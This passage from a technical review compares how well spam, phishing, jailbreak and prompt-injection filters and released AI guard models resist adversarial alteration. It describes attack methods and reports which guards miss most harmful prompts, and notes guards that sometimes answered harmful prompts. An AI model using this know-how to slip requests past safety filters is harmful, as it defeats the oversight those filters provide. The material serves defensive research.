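|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, word counts | 0.3% | 77% | 13% | 16% | 13% | 13% |
| Random forest, word counts | 0.3% | 62% | 13% | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Boosted trees, word counts | 0.4% | 63% | 10% | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| fastText | 0.3% | 97% | 76% | 71% | 33% | 33% |
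| Convolutional network | 1.8% | 86% | 36% | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| LSTM | 2.9% | 94% | 50% | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| BERT | 0.3% | 99% | 94% | 96% | 95% | 41% |

BERT's lead over the word-count filters and fastText can't come from a lower threshold for flagging spam, because these five filters flagged about the same share of ordinary messages. But robustness didn't always rise with complexity. Under every alteration, fastText caught more spam than the more complex convolutional network, and raised fewer false alarms.

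The word-count filters may look somewhat worse in this table than they are. The SVM caught 90 percent of unaltered spam in the full test set, but only 77 percent of the messages used for the attacks before they were altered. The paper describes those messages as a random sample, but if they were, the gap is too large to be chance. Even so, it is far smaller than the SVM's fall from 77 to 13 percent once the messages were altered.

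BERT was weakest against letters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin ones, such as the Cyrillic "а". If an attacker can choose the best alteration for each message, BERT catches at most 41 percent of spam and the LSTM at most 50 percent. But the LSTM also flags almost ten times as many ordinary messages as BERT, so the test doesn't show which is more robust. Invisible characters hardly affected BERT, probably because its standard preprocessing deletes most of them. A similar step that converts lookalike letters to Latin ones would help any of these filters.

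Retraining BERT on spam with both visible and hidden changes raised its detection of messages with lookalike letters from 41 to 99.5 percent. When the retraining set included only inserted letters and invisible characters, BERT did almost as well on the other visible changes but caught only 80 percent of spam with lookalike letters. The team retrained only BERT this way. In the hate-speech test, character-based logistic regression also improved a great deal with retraining, so retraining the simpler filters the same way might remove some of the retrained BERT's advantage.

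*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on fraudulent text messages in English and Swahili. A language model altered the messages at three strengths. The table shows F1 scores for the strongest alterations.

| Filter | Unaltered | Characters disguised | Spacing changed | Key words translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, word counts | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
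| Boosted trees, word counts | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| mBERT | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The benefit of pretraining is clearest with translated inputs. The encoders mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa had been pretrained on text in many languages, so they represented a word and its translation similarly. A filter that counts words treats an English word and its Swahili equivalent as unrelated features, so retraining helps only with translations that appear in the new examples.

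The word-count filters and the convolutional network faced general alterations, while the encoders faced changes to the words that received most of their attention. This probably made the encoders look worse, because in preliminary tests general alterations reduced their F1 scores by less than 3 percent. The test included only about 71 fraudulent messages, so the small differences between mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa may be due to chance, but the gap between them and the word-count filters is much too large to be explained that way. At the lowest attack strength, though, every filter lost less than 6 percent of its F1 score, so word counts can be adequate against light alteration.

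### A tie on phishing emails

Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, compared logistic regression on single words and word pairs with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and found no advantage for DistilBERT. Logistic regression labelled 98.6 percent of ordinary emails and 64.0 percent of altered ones correctly, compared with 99.0 and 63.6 percent for DistilBERT. The altered set contained 275 emails, so logistic regression labelled only one more of them correctly than DistilBERT did.

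This result is weaker evidence of equal robustness than it seems. Most of the errors were false alarms. DistilBERT flagged 76 percent of the altered legitimate emails and missed only 9 percent of the altered phishing emails, while logistic regression flagged 70 percent and missed 13 percent. Both filters did only slightly better than labelling every email as phishing, which would have been right 59 percent of the time. The altered emails also came from a different collection than the ordinary ones, and the test didn't include their unaltered versions, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar emails and not from the alterations.

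The two filters' errors only partly overlapped. Both were wrong on 75 emails, only logistic regression was wrong on 24, and only DistilBERT was wrong on 25. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (Gao and Huang, 2017) had reported a similar pattern in comments on news articles. A logistic regression that used character sequences caught misspelled slurs that an LSTM missed, and the LSTM caught insults made up of ordinary words. Taking the higher of the two scores for each comment raised the share of hateful comments caught from about 50 to 68 percent. However, the share of flagged comments that were hateful fell to 54 percent, from 57 percent for logistic regression alone and 61 percent for the LSTM alone.

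The spam test shows the same trade-off under deliberate attack. Salman and colleagues flagged any message that fastText, the LSTM or BERT flagged, and caught 83 percent of spam with lookalike letters, more than any of the three caught alone. A majority vote caught only 45 percent, because the alteration often fooled at least two of the filters. But flagging on a single vote includes every filter's false alarms, so the false positive rate can't be lower than the LSTM's 2.9 percent.

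### One architecture, different training data

How a filter is trained can matter as much as any of these differences between models. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) compares filters that look for prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its original ones. Two of the filters used the same encoder architecture. ProtectAI v2, a published classifier, caught all 300 disguised prompts in the test. The other caught 18.2 percent, because its developers had deliberately left disguised prompts out of its training data.

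The second filter caught every attack of the two kinds that were in its training data, while ProtectAI v2 caught 79 percent of one kind and 81 percent of the other. A comparison on only one kind of attack could have made either filter look far better, depending on which kind was used.

Developers of inexpensive safety filters can both use character sequences and train on disguised text. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes linear classifiers for jailbreaks that do both. They also use eight signals that don't depend on recognising any word, including punctuation density, the share of capital letters and repeated characters. In the same study, a fine-tuned language model with 130 million parameters took about 1.7 seconds per request without a graphics processor, which is too slow for a filter that has to run on ordinary hardware.

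### Different models with the same features

In the text tests, simple and complex filters usually read different features, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the model. Image tests avoid this because every model receives the same pixels. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They took 100 images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each one. They measured the size of each change in four ways: the number of pixels changed, the total change, the straight-line distance and the largest change to any pixel.

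Accuracy and complexity were both poor predictors of robustness. Random forests and boosted trees were among the most accurate models on ordinary images, but they were the easiest to fool by all four measures. The linear models were less accurate, but fooling them required larger changes. An SVM with a curved boundary seemed the hardest to fool and was about as accurate as the trees. A small neural network was about as robust as a model built from 60 linear classifiers.

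The comparison favours the neural network and the curved SVM, because the team had to search for changes that fooled them and could have missed the smallest ones. For the trees and linear models, a solver found the exact smallest change, so differences in attack quality do not explain why the trees were weaker than the linear models.

Kantchelian and colleagues also compared linear models trained with two different penalties. The model with a penalty on $\|w\|_1$ was easier to fool than the one with a Euclidean penalty. They attribute this to its large weights on a few pixels, the same weakness as in the single-word filter described earlier.

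To make boosted trees more robust, the team then trained each new tree on images altered to fool the trees before it, with at most 28 of the 784 pixels changed. Training ran for 1,000 rounds and used more than 11 million altered images. The retrained trees were the hardest model to fool by changing a few pixels, and their accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly, but they were easier to fool than the original trees by the other three measures. Retraining a filter against one kind of change can therefore weaken it against another, and a test that uses only the first kind would miss this.

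### Fewer output labels

A classifier can also be simple because it has few labels to choose from. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) studied this with networks that all had to answer the same question about small photographs, such as whether a picture shows a dog. Some networks learned only two labels, "dog" and "other", while others learned up to ten, with separate labels for cats, aeroplanes and so on. An attack counted as a success only if it made a network label a dog as something else or something else as a dog, so confusing a cat with an aeroplane didn't count against a network with more labels.

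After adversarial training, networks with two or four labels were clearly more robust than networks with ten. Reducing the number from ten to six made little difference. But with ordinary training and no attacker, additional labels made the networks slightly more accurate. Detailed labels seem to give a network useful information about ordinary images but make robust classification harder to learn.

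The team used this finding to build a more robust ten-label classifier. They trained one yes-or-no network for each label and chose the label whose network gave the highest score. With ResNet-18, a common network design, and a limit on the straight-line size of the change, robust accuracy rose from 0.615 to 0.635 while clean accuracy fell from 0.890 to 0.869. When the limit applied to each pixel instead, robust accuracy rose from 0.432 to 0.444 and clean accuracy also rose, from 0.766 to 0.805.

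The combined classifier contains ten networks instead of one, so it is simple only in what each network has to decide. The added parameters probably don't explain the gain, because ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 0.612 as a single ten-label network, almost the same as ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same design.

Qian and colleagues suggest that an airport scanner could learn to detect hazardous items instead of naming hundreds of objects. By the same reasoning, a safety filter for requests about biological weapons might be more robust if it learned only that category and treated everything else as one class. The experiment with a single yes-or-no question supports this idea better than the combination of ten networks does. To fool the combination, an attacker had to raise another network's score above the correct one's, whereas a disguised request only has to lower one filter's score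 below its threshold.

The benefit may not carry over to text, since the experiments tested adversarially trained networks on images with small pixel changes. In text, detailed labels might help a filter recognise harmful requests that use unfamiliar wording. An operator covering many categories would also need many one-category filters. If ten such filters each flag a different 0.1 percent of harmless requests, together they flag 1 percent.

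## Do larger language-model classifiers resist attack better?

Language models often come in families with the same design but different sizes, from millions to billions of parameters. Developers can measure the effect of size by turning each model in a family into a classifier for the same task, using the same training examples and inputs. In such experiments, larger classifiers are often harder to fool, but not on every task. Training on attacks helps classifiers of every size, though mainly against attacks similar to the ones they were trained on.

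### Early evidence from images

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested how network size affects adversarial training on handwritten digits, starting with a very small network and repeatedly doubling its size. During training, an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 1, and searched for the worst change in many small steps. The smallest networks could learn to read ordinary digits, but after training on these attacks they gave every image the same label. Larger networks learned to classify the attacked images, and their loss under attack kept falling as they grew.

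The paper explains this geometrically. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the small boxes that mark how far an attacker can move each point. A boundary that avoids every box has to bend more, and a small network may be unable to represent it. Nakkiran later formalized this idea in theorems.

Even with ordinary training, larger networks were better at resisting a quick, single-step attack. Resisting the slower search required both a larger network and training on strong attacks. When the attacker could make large changes, networks trained on the single-step attack learned to resist it but had no resistance to the slower search. Training on strong attacks made even a large network less accurate when there was no attacker. On small photographs, it labelled 95.2 percent of images correctly after ordinary training. After training on strong attacks, it labelled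 87.3 percent correctly without an attacker and 45.8 percent with one.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found a steadier benefit from size across many existing image networks. The average attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50 percent for small networks to under 15 percent for the largest. But the images were altered with random noise, masks and common kinds of corruption, not with changes optimised against a particular network, so the result provides little evidence about optimised attacks.

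### Size without training on attacks

Howe and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on text. They used ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. All ten were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little besides size. They also used newer Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that outputs a label, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of each task.

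The classifiers were tested on six tasks. Four were detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, judging whether chatbot answers were helpful, and judging whether they were harmless. The other two were artificial: deciding whether two passwords match, and whether the first of two words is longer than the second. Besides the calculated and random ten-token attacks described earlier, the team used an attack that adds 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. This attack needs only the classifier's outputs, not its internals.

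On ordinary spam, size made almost no difference. The smallest Pythia classifier was right 98 percent of the time and the largest 99 percent. Under the calculated attack, the effect of size depended on the task:

- On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100 percent against the smallest Pythia classifier to under 20 percent against the largest.
- On spam, it rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters, although the larger model is more than 50 times the size of the smaller one.
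- On word length, size made no difference.

Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were just as inconsistent. Size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and its effect on helpfulness was unclear. The gaps in robustness between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, partly because the Qwen2.5 models cover a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's much larger training set, part of which came from larger models, also helped narrow the gaps. If so, better pretraining can give a small classifier some of the robustness that would otherwise require more parameters.

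Larger classifiers always take more computation to attack. Attacks on larger Pythia classifiers usually needed more steps as well. Attacks on Qwen2.5 classifiers needed about the same number of steps at every size, so the larger ones took more computation to attack only because they took more computation to run. The extra computation needed to run a larger model protects a filter only if the attacker pays for it.

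The team also attacked Qwen2.5 chatbots to see how often they would answer harmful questions they had refused before the attack. Larger chatbots were consistently more robust. Unlike the classifiers, the chatbots had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it.

### Size with training on attacks

To test that explanation, the team trained the classifiers on attacked texts. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts using the current version of the classifier, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some unaltered. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90 percent to under 20 percent within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5 percent for every size of model. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

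Even a classifier with 7.6 million parameters could learn to withstand this attack, whereas the small image networks had collapsed. This is probably because the image attacker could change every pixel, while the text attacker could only add ten tokens to the end of a message. The rest of the message stayed intact, so the classifier only had to learn to ignore the addition.

Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. Adversarial training didn't widen the gap between large and small models, though large classifiers that started with an advantage kept it.

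### Attacks that were not in the training

The benefit of size was clearest when the attack differed slightly from the one in training. After training against attacks that added tokens to the end of a text, larger classifiers kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the tokens 90 percent of the way through. Smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. But when the attacker put the tokens at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect the classifiers. Howe and colleagues ran this last test only once per model because it took a lot of compute, but the failure occurred at all sizes.

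Larger classifiers didn't benefit more from every kind of transfer. Training on the calculated attack also protected classifiers against the 25-token attack, about equally at every size. Training on random tokens reduced the calculated attack's success against small classifiers from over 95 percent to under 75 percent, but did little for larger ones. The team suspects that simple training was enough to fix the small classifiers' worst weaknesses, while the larger ones needed training on stronger attacks to improve.

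Developers can also protect a classifier by varying the attacks in training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score texts, including search rankers and reward models, which rate chatbot answers during training. An attack succeeded if, for example, small edits to a bad answer gave it a higher score than a good one. Training on one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Combining character edits, calculated token swaps, inserted text and small shifts in the numbers that represent each token worked better. Sometimes the combination protected against an attack better than training on that attack alone, and it could also improve performance on ordinary text.

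The test allowed up to 512 editing steps per text, with 256 candidate edits at each step. Tamber and colleagues found that weaker attacks could make the models look more robust than they were.

### What happens when both sides spend more?

A developer can spend more computation on adversarial training, and an attacker can spend more on searching for a way through. Howe and colleagues compared the two by measuring how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2 percent success rate. If $D$ is the developer's computation and $A$ is the attacker's, the relationship is roughly

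$$A\propto D^{\,s}$$

The exponent $s$ is the slope of the line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. If $s=1$, doubling the computation used for training forces the attacker to double theirs to keep the same success rate. The slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia classifier on the spam task. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much. If the attacker also used four times as much, attacks would succeed more often than before.

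For any given amount of adversarial training, larger classifiers took more compute to attack, although the slope stayed below 1. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking could eventually take more compute than defending if this trend continued far enough beyond the model sizes they tested, but they don't predict that it will. They also found a lower slope when the test used a different attack from the one in training. This matters for deployed filters because attackers can choose whichever attack works.

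The slope doesn't reflect that the developer trains the classifier once, while an attacker using this method has to repeat the search for every text. This difference favours the developer, unless somebody finds an alteration that works on many texts and shares it.

### The cost of making a larger model robust

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used Howe and colleagues' public data to estimate how the computation needed for adversarial training grows with classifier size. Canale registered the method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes, which prevents choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. The analysis covered eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It counted the total computation, including the search for attacks, that each classifier needed before the calculated attack succeeded at most 10 percent of the time.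 Accuracy on unaltered text also had to stay within two points of its starting value.

On spam, the computation needed grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a classifier ten times as large needed about four times as much. The larger classifier needed only about 38 percent as many training examples, but each example took about ten times as much computation to process.

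| Task | Exponent | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

Canale compares these exponents with 1 because the computation for pretraining a Pythia model grows in direct proportion to its size. An exponent below 1 means that adversarial training computation shrinks relative to pretraining as models grow. On spam, it fell from about 0.3 percent of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. So for a company that pretrains its own large models, making one robust to this attack is a small extra expense. A developer who downloads a pretrained model for free doesn't get this benefit, and spends less by choosing a small model, both on adversarial training and on running the filter for every request.

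The exponent may be too low. To keep total training compute similar across models, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, strengthening the training attack as the rounds went on. The small models therefore spent longer training on weak attacks, which probably raised the compute measured for them. The four smallest models were all trained the same way, but the interval for their exponent runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the overall estimate is too low. There are also hints in the data that the exponent rises with model size, and many guard models are larger than the largest model in the analysis.

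The estimate also applies only to one kind of attack, which was used in both training and testing. When the classifiers were trained on random tokens instead, none of any size reduced the calculated attack's success rate to 10 percent. The lowest rates were between 15 and 35 percent. Training against a strong attack therefore mattered more than model size.

### Released guard models under attack

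Guard models that companies have released are closer to what operators use, but the comparison is less controlled. Bassani and Sanchez tested fifteen guards, including four pairs in which a company released the same guard in two sizes. The table shows how many of 100 dangerous prompts each guard missed. For typos and disguised keywords, the attacker could choose the most damaging kind for each prompt. A nested story hides the request in a fictional scene. The calculated token is a single token chosen using the guard's internals. The last column instead shows how many of 100 harmless prompts each guard flagged when every keyword had one wrong letter.

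| Guard model | As written | Worst typo | Worst disguise | Nested story | One calculated token | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3 | 44 | 50 | 62 | 44 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 20 | 32 | 15 | 54 | 2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26 | 56 | 64 | 27 | 53 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 48 | 64 | 33 | 61 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 62 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 32 | 27 |
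| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 27 |

Meta's larger Llama Guard 3 was much better than the smaller one at recognising misspelled and disguised requests. The difference on typos between the 2B and 9B versions of Google's ShieldGemma is small and, with only 100 prompts, could be due to chance. The gap looks somewhat larger in attack success rates, which are about 41 percent for the 2B version and 28 percent for the 9B version, assuming typos never helped either guard catch a request it would otherwise have missed.

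The larger guard did worse against the calculated token in three of the four pairs. Each gap could be due to chance, but together they give no sign that size helps. Every guard in the test missed at least 81 of the 100 prompts when the attack used four calculated tokens. Larger models tend to have better language skills, which help with reading misspelled text, but a calculated attack exploits the guard's own internals, and more parameters don't remove that weakness by themselves. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that the effect of size was unreliable before adversarial training.

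Size had no consistent effect on how often the Granite Guardian models flagged misspelled harmless prompts. In the older pair, the smaller model flagged 62 percent and the larger one 27 percent, while in the newer pair the smaller flagged 19 percent and the larger 27 percent. When digits replaced letters, all four models flagged more than 90 percent of the harmless prompts. They seem to flag prompts for the unusual spelling itself, so their low miss rates don't show that they interpreted the requests correctly.

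Their perfect or near-perfect results on nested stories were also fragile. Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the story's wording while keeping its logic, and Granite Guardian 3 2B then missed up to 98 of the 100 prompts. The 8B version missed 29, and the two Granite Guardian 3.1 models missed 51 and 52. The training data had probably included the original story or something similar. The larger model did far better in the older pair, but size made almost no difference in the newer one.

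### Why smaller guards won in another test

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma models on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. In both families, the smaller model labelled more prompts correctly than the larger one.

| Guard model | All prompts correct | Harmless correct | Harmful correct |
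|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 97.3% | 21.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 94.3% | 44.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 95.9% | 32.2% |

Young suggests that larger guards may memorise patterns from their training data and so generalise less well. For Llama Guard 3, a difference in thresholds explains much of the gap. The smaller guard wrongly flagged 36 percent of the harmless prompts, compared with 3 percent for the larger one. If the larger guard also flagged a random third of the prompts it now lets through, it would make about as many errors on harmless prompts as the smaller guard, and it would catch 48 percent of the harmful ones instead of 22. Lowering its threshold would probably work better than flagging at random, so a comparison at the same false positive rate might show little difference.

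Overall accuracy is also misleading here because about two thirds of the prompts are harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would be 65 percent accurate, which is better than seven of the ten guards tested.

Thresholds explain less of the gap for ShieldGemma. The two versions did almost equally well on harmless prompts, but the smaller one caught 13 percentage points more of the harmful ones. The wording of the guard's instructions may have contributed. When Young tried seven sets of instructions with ShieldGemma 2B, its accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 percent, a much larger difference than the 8-point gap between the two sizes. Young didn't run this experiment on the larger version, which might have been the more accurate of the two with other instructions. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate guard in the test, varied by only about 1 point with different instructions.

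The two studies also used different kinds of harmful prompt. Bassani and Sanchez mostly made small changes to short, plainly dangerous requests, while many of Young's prompts were jailbreaks that people had shared online. For shared jailbreaks, the studies' results on Llama Guard 3 agree. When Bassani and Sanchez put their dangerous requests into 84 shared jailbreak templates, the smaller guard missed 5 percent and the larger one missed 10 percent. The smaller guard also flagged 15 percent of harmless requests in the same templates, compared with 8 percent for the larger one.

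Young also wrote 145 new prompts, most of which presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0 percent on the published prompts and only 33.8 percent on the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1 to 24.8 percent, mostly because the new set had a smaller share of harmless prompts, which this guard nearly always labels correctly. They made up more than a third of the published set and only 7 percent of the new one. On harmful prompts alone, its accuracy was roughly 20 percent in both sets. The smaller Llama Guard 3 caught about half of the new harmful prompts, probably in part because it flags more text in general.

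Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety 8B did this in 13.6 percent of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1 percent, and some of those answers contained harmful material that the guard should have blocked. A keyword list or a logistic regression can't fail in this way because it doesn't generate text.

### Guards of equal size can differ just as much

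Small and large versions of a released guard usually differ in more than size. Llama Guard 3 1B, for example, comes from Llama 3.2, while the 8B version comes from Llama 3.1. Comparisons between guards of equal size show how much other choices can matter.

Meta's original Llama Guard and two NVIDIA guards were all built on Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. With the worst typo for each prompt, Meta's guard missed 48 of Bassani and Sanchez's 100 dangerous prompts, while NVIDIA's permissive and defensive versions missed 39 and 24. The general-purpose model Mistral 7B missed 50 with one set of instructions and 36 with another. None of these guards flagged more than 3 percent of misspelled harmless prompts, so the better ones weren't simply flagging every misspelling. Differences in training or instructions mattered about as much as the difference in size between the 1- and 8-billion-parameter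 versions of Llama Guard 3.

Other recent work also gives training more weight than size:

- *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared small and large versions of Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian across many subject areas, and the larger version wasn't consistently better.
- *UniGuard* (2026) trained guards to handle formats they hadn't seen before, such as new kinds of interface between a user and an AI system. Starting from a guard with 4 or 8 billion parameters brought only marginal gains over one with 0.6 billion. The training itself helped much more, since the 4-billion-parameter guard greatly outperformed its original version.
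- *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. Three guards with 1 to 2 billion parameters had been inconsistent in much the same way as larger ones, and they also became much more consistent.

Only the paraphrase study comes close to testing adversarial robustness, and consistent scores can still be wrong. Still, all three studies suggest that developers with a small guard model should try training it better before moving to a larger one.

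### Adding protection to an existing guard

Retraining a large guard is expensive, so Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, added small trainable parts to guards and left the original parameters unchanged. Their method corrects the numbers that represent each token before the rest of the guard processes them. If $x$ is the original representation, the corrected one is

$$\tilde{x}=x+\gamma\,\Delta(x)$$

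Here $\Delta$ is a small network that computes the correction, and $\gamma$ controls its strength. Because $\gamma$ starts at about zero, the guard at first behaves as it did before. Training then increases the correction where it helps undo an alteration. The method also adjusts how much weight later layers give to each token, because the team found that successful attacks spread the guard's attention away from the important words.

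They trained these parts on 300 ordinary and 300 altered texts, then tested Llama Guard 3 8B with twelve attacks on three collections of text. The table shows average accuracy across the attacks and accuracy on unaltered text.

| Test collection | Attacked, original guard | Attacked, protected guard | Unaltered, protected guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 92% |
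| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 92% |

The protection adds less than 0.1 percent to the guard's parameter count and about 2 percent to its running time. The main drawback is that accuracy on unaltered text fell by 8 percentage points, from 100 percent. That starting figure is artificial, because the team kept only texts on which Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and human checkers agreed, which guaranteed that the original guard was right on all of them. A competing method that Lv and colleagues adapted for comparison reached roughly 70 percent accuracy under attack and lost between 2 and 7 points on unaltered text.

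With only the correction to the token representations, accuracy on BeaverTails was between 58 and 72 percent under five of the attacks. Adding an adjustment in every fifth layer raised it to between 94 and 98 percent. Attacks that rewrite sentences remained the hardest to resist, with accuracy on AdvBench at 73 percent under one and 66 percent under another.

These gains may not carry over fully to a deployed filter. The training texts came from the same three collections as the test texts and included the same broad kinds of alteration, so the test provides little evidence about new attacks. The protected guard was also slightly more accurate on altered BeaverTails texts than on unaltered ones. It may have learned to treat signs of alteration as signs of harm, as the Granite Guardian models seem to do. The results combine harmful and harmless texts, so they can't rule this out.

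## Can a filter be built so that certain changes cannot fool it?

Some filters are designed to guarantee that a specified kind of change can't fool them, however many tries the attacker gets. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this, because it protects mainly against attacks like those in the training set, and testing can miss an alteration that works. Providing this guarantee restricts what a filter can learn, which usually makes it less accurate on unaltered text.

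### Scores that can only rise

A classifier is monotone if raising a feature never lowers its score. For two lists of features $x$ and $x'$, this means

$$x_i\le x'_i\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x)\le f(x')$$

If the features are word counts, adding words to a message can only raise those counts, so no addition can get a blocked message through. Keyword lists already have this property.

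Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave learned filters the same property by forbidding negative weights. Their logistic regression flags a message when

$$w^\top x\ge |b|,\qquad w_i\ge 0\ \text{ for every } i$$

The constant $b$ has to be negative, because otherwise the filter would flag even an empty message. Ordinary training gives negative weights to words typical of harmless messages, but here training resets every negative weight to zero after each step. Harmless messages still help set the threshold $|b|$, but their typical words no longer lower a message's score.

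Suppose an ordinary filter gives "pick", "lock" and "neighbour's" a weight of 1 each, gives "shed" and "garden" a weight of −1 each, and blocks any message that scores at least 1.5. A monotone version keeps the positive weights and the threshold but sets the negative weights to zero.

| Message | Ordinary filter | Monotone filter |
|---|---|---|
| *How do I pick a lock on my neighbour's door?* | 3, blocked | 3, blocked |
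| The same, followed by *I'm also painting my shed and my garden fence* | 1, allowed | 3, blocked |
| *Help me pick a lock for my shed* | 1, allowed | 2, blocked |

Attackers can no longer get past the filter by adding innocent words, but the filter now blocks the harmless request despite its innocent context. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would let that request through, but it would also allow *How do I pick the lock on a stranger's car?*, which scores 2.

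For text, the guarantee covers fewer additions than it seems to. Inserting a space or letter into "lock" removes that word from the count, so the score can fall. If the filter counts word pairs, inserting a word between two others removes a pair. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that proportions have a similar problem, because anything an attacker adds lowers the share of everything else. A monotone filter therefore needs features that additions can't reduce, such as plain counts.

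### What monotone filters cost

Fleshman and colleagues tested the constraint on two collections of emails and on Windows programs. The email filters used the 10,000 most common words. For the programs, they used MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and constrained every layer.

| Data | Ordinary accuracy | Monotone accuracy | Additions that fooled the ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|---|
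| Emails, 2006 | 96.5% | 82.6% | 7 words, on every spam message |
| Emails, 2007 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 4 words, on every spam message |
| Windows programs | 94.1% | 89.4% | An unused section, on 95.4% of malicious files |

If a monotone email filter caught a spam message, adding words could not get that message past it. But about 66 percent of the emails were spam, so labelling everything as spam would have been right that often. On the 2006 emails, the monotone filter caught only 82 percent of spam, and its reported precision implies that it flagged about 15 percent of legitimate messages.

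The monotone version of MalConv still missed 0.6 percent of the altered files, because adding to a file could also remove a feature. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a filler value, and after training, this filler slightly raised a file's malware score. The added section replaced some of the filler and so lowered the score. Forcing the filler to have no effect on the score would prevent these misses.

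Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, chose features to suit the guarantee. They asked how easily an attacker could change each feature of a Windows program in either direction, and they dropped those that were easy to change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They reversed others, such as the feature for a trusted company's digital signature, which is 1 when the signature is missing because an attacker can easily strip a signature but can't easily obtain one. At a false positive rate of about 1 percent, an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6 percent of malware, and the monotone one detected 61.9 percent. The 13-point gap comes from both the constraint and the dropped features.

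Much of that loss is avoidable if the two classifiers run side by side and either can flag a program. At a false positive rate of about 1 percent, one such combination detected 73 percent of malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotone classifier caught 56 percent of the malware, and an attacker can't hide those programs with the changes the guarantee covers. Detecting the other 17 percent depends on the ordinary classifier, which an attacker can fool by adding to a program.

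Microsoft runs monotone classifiers in this way. It added the first ones to its Defender antivirus in late 2018, alongside its ordinary models, and later reported that one of them was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Its account also shows that it can be wrong to assume attackers cannot get trusted certificates. Some had impersonated legitimate businesses to get certificates to sign their malware with. A model that treated a missing signature as suspicious would have rated the signed malware as less suspicious, but Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates.

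### Why the features matter more than the constraint

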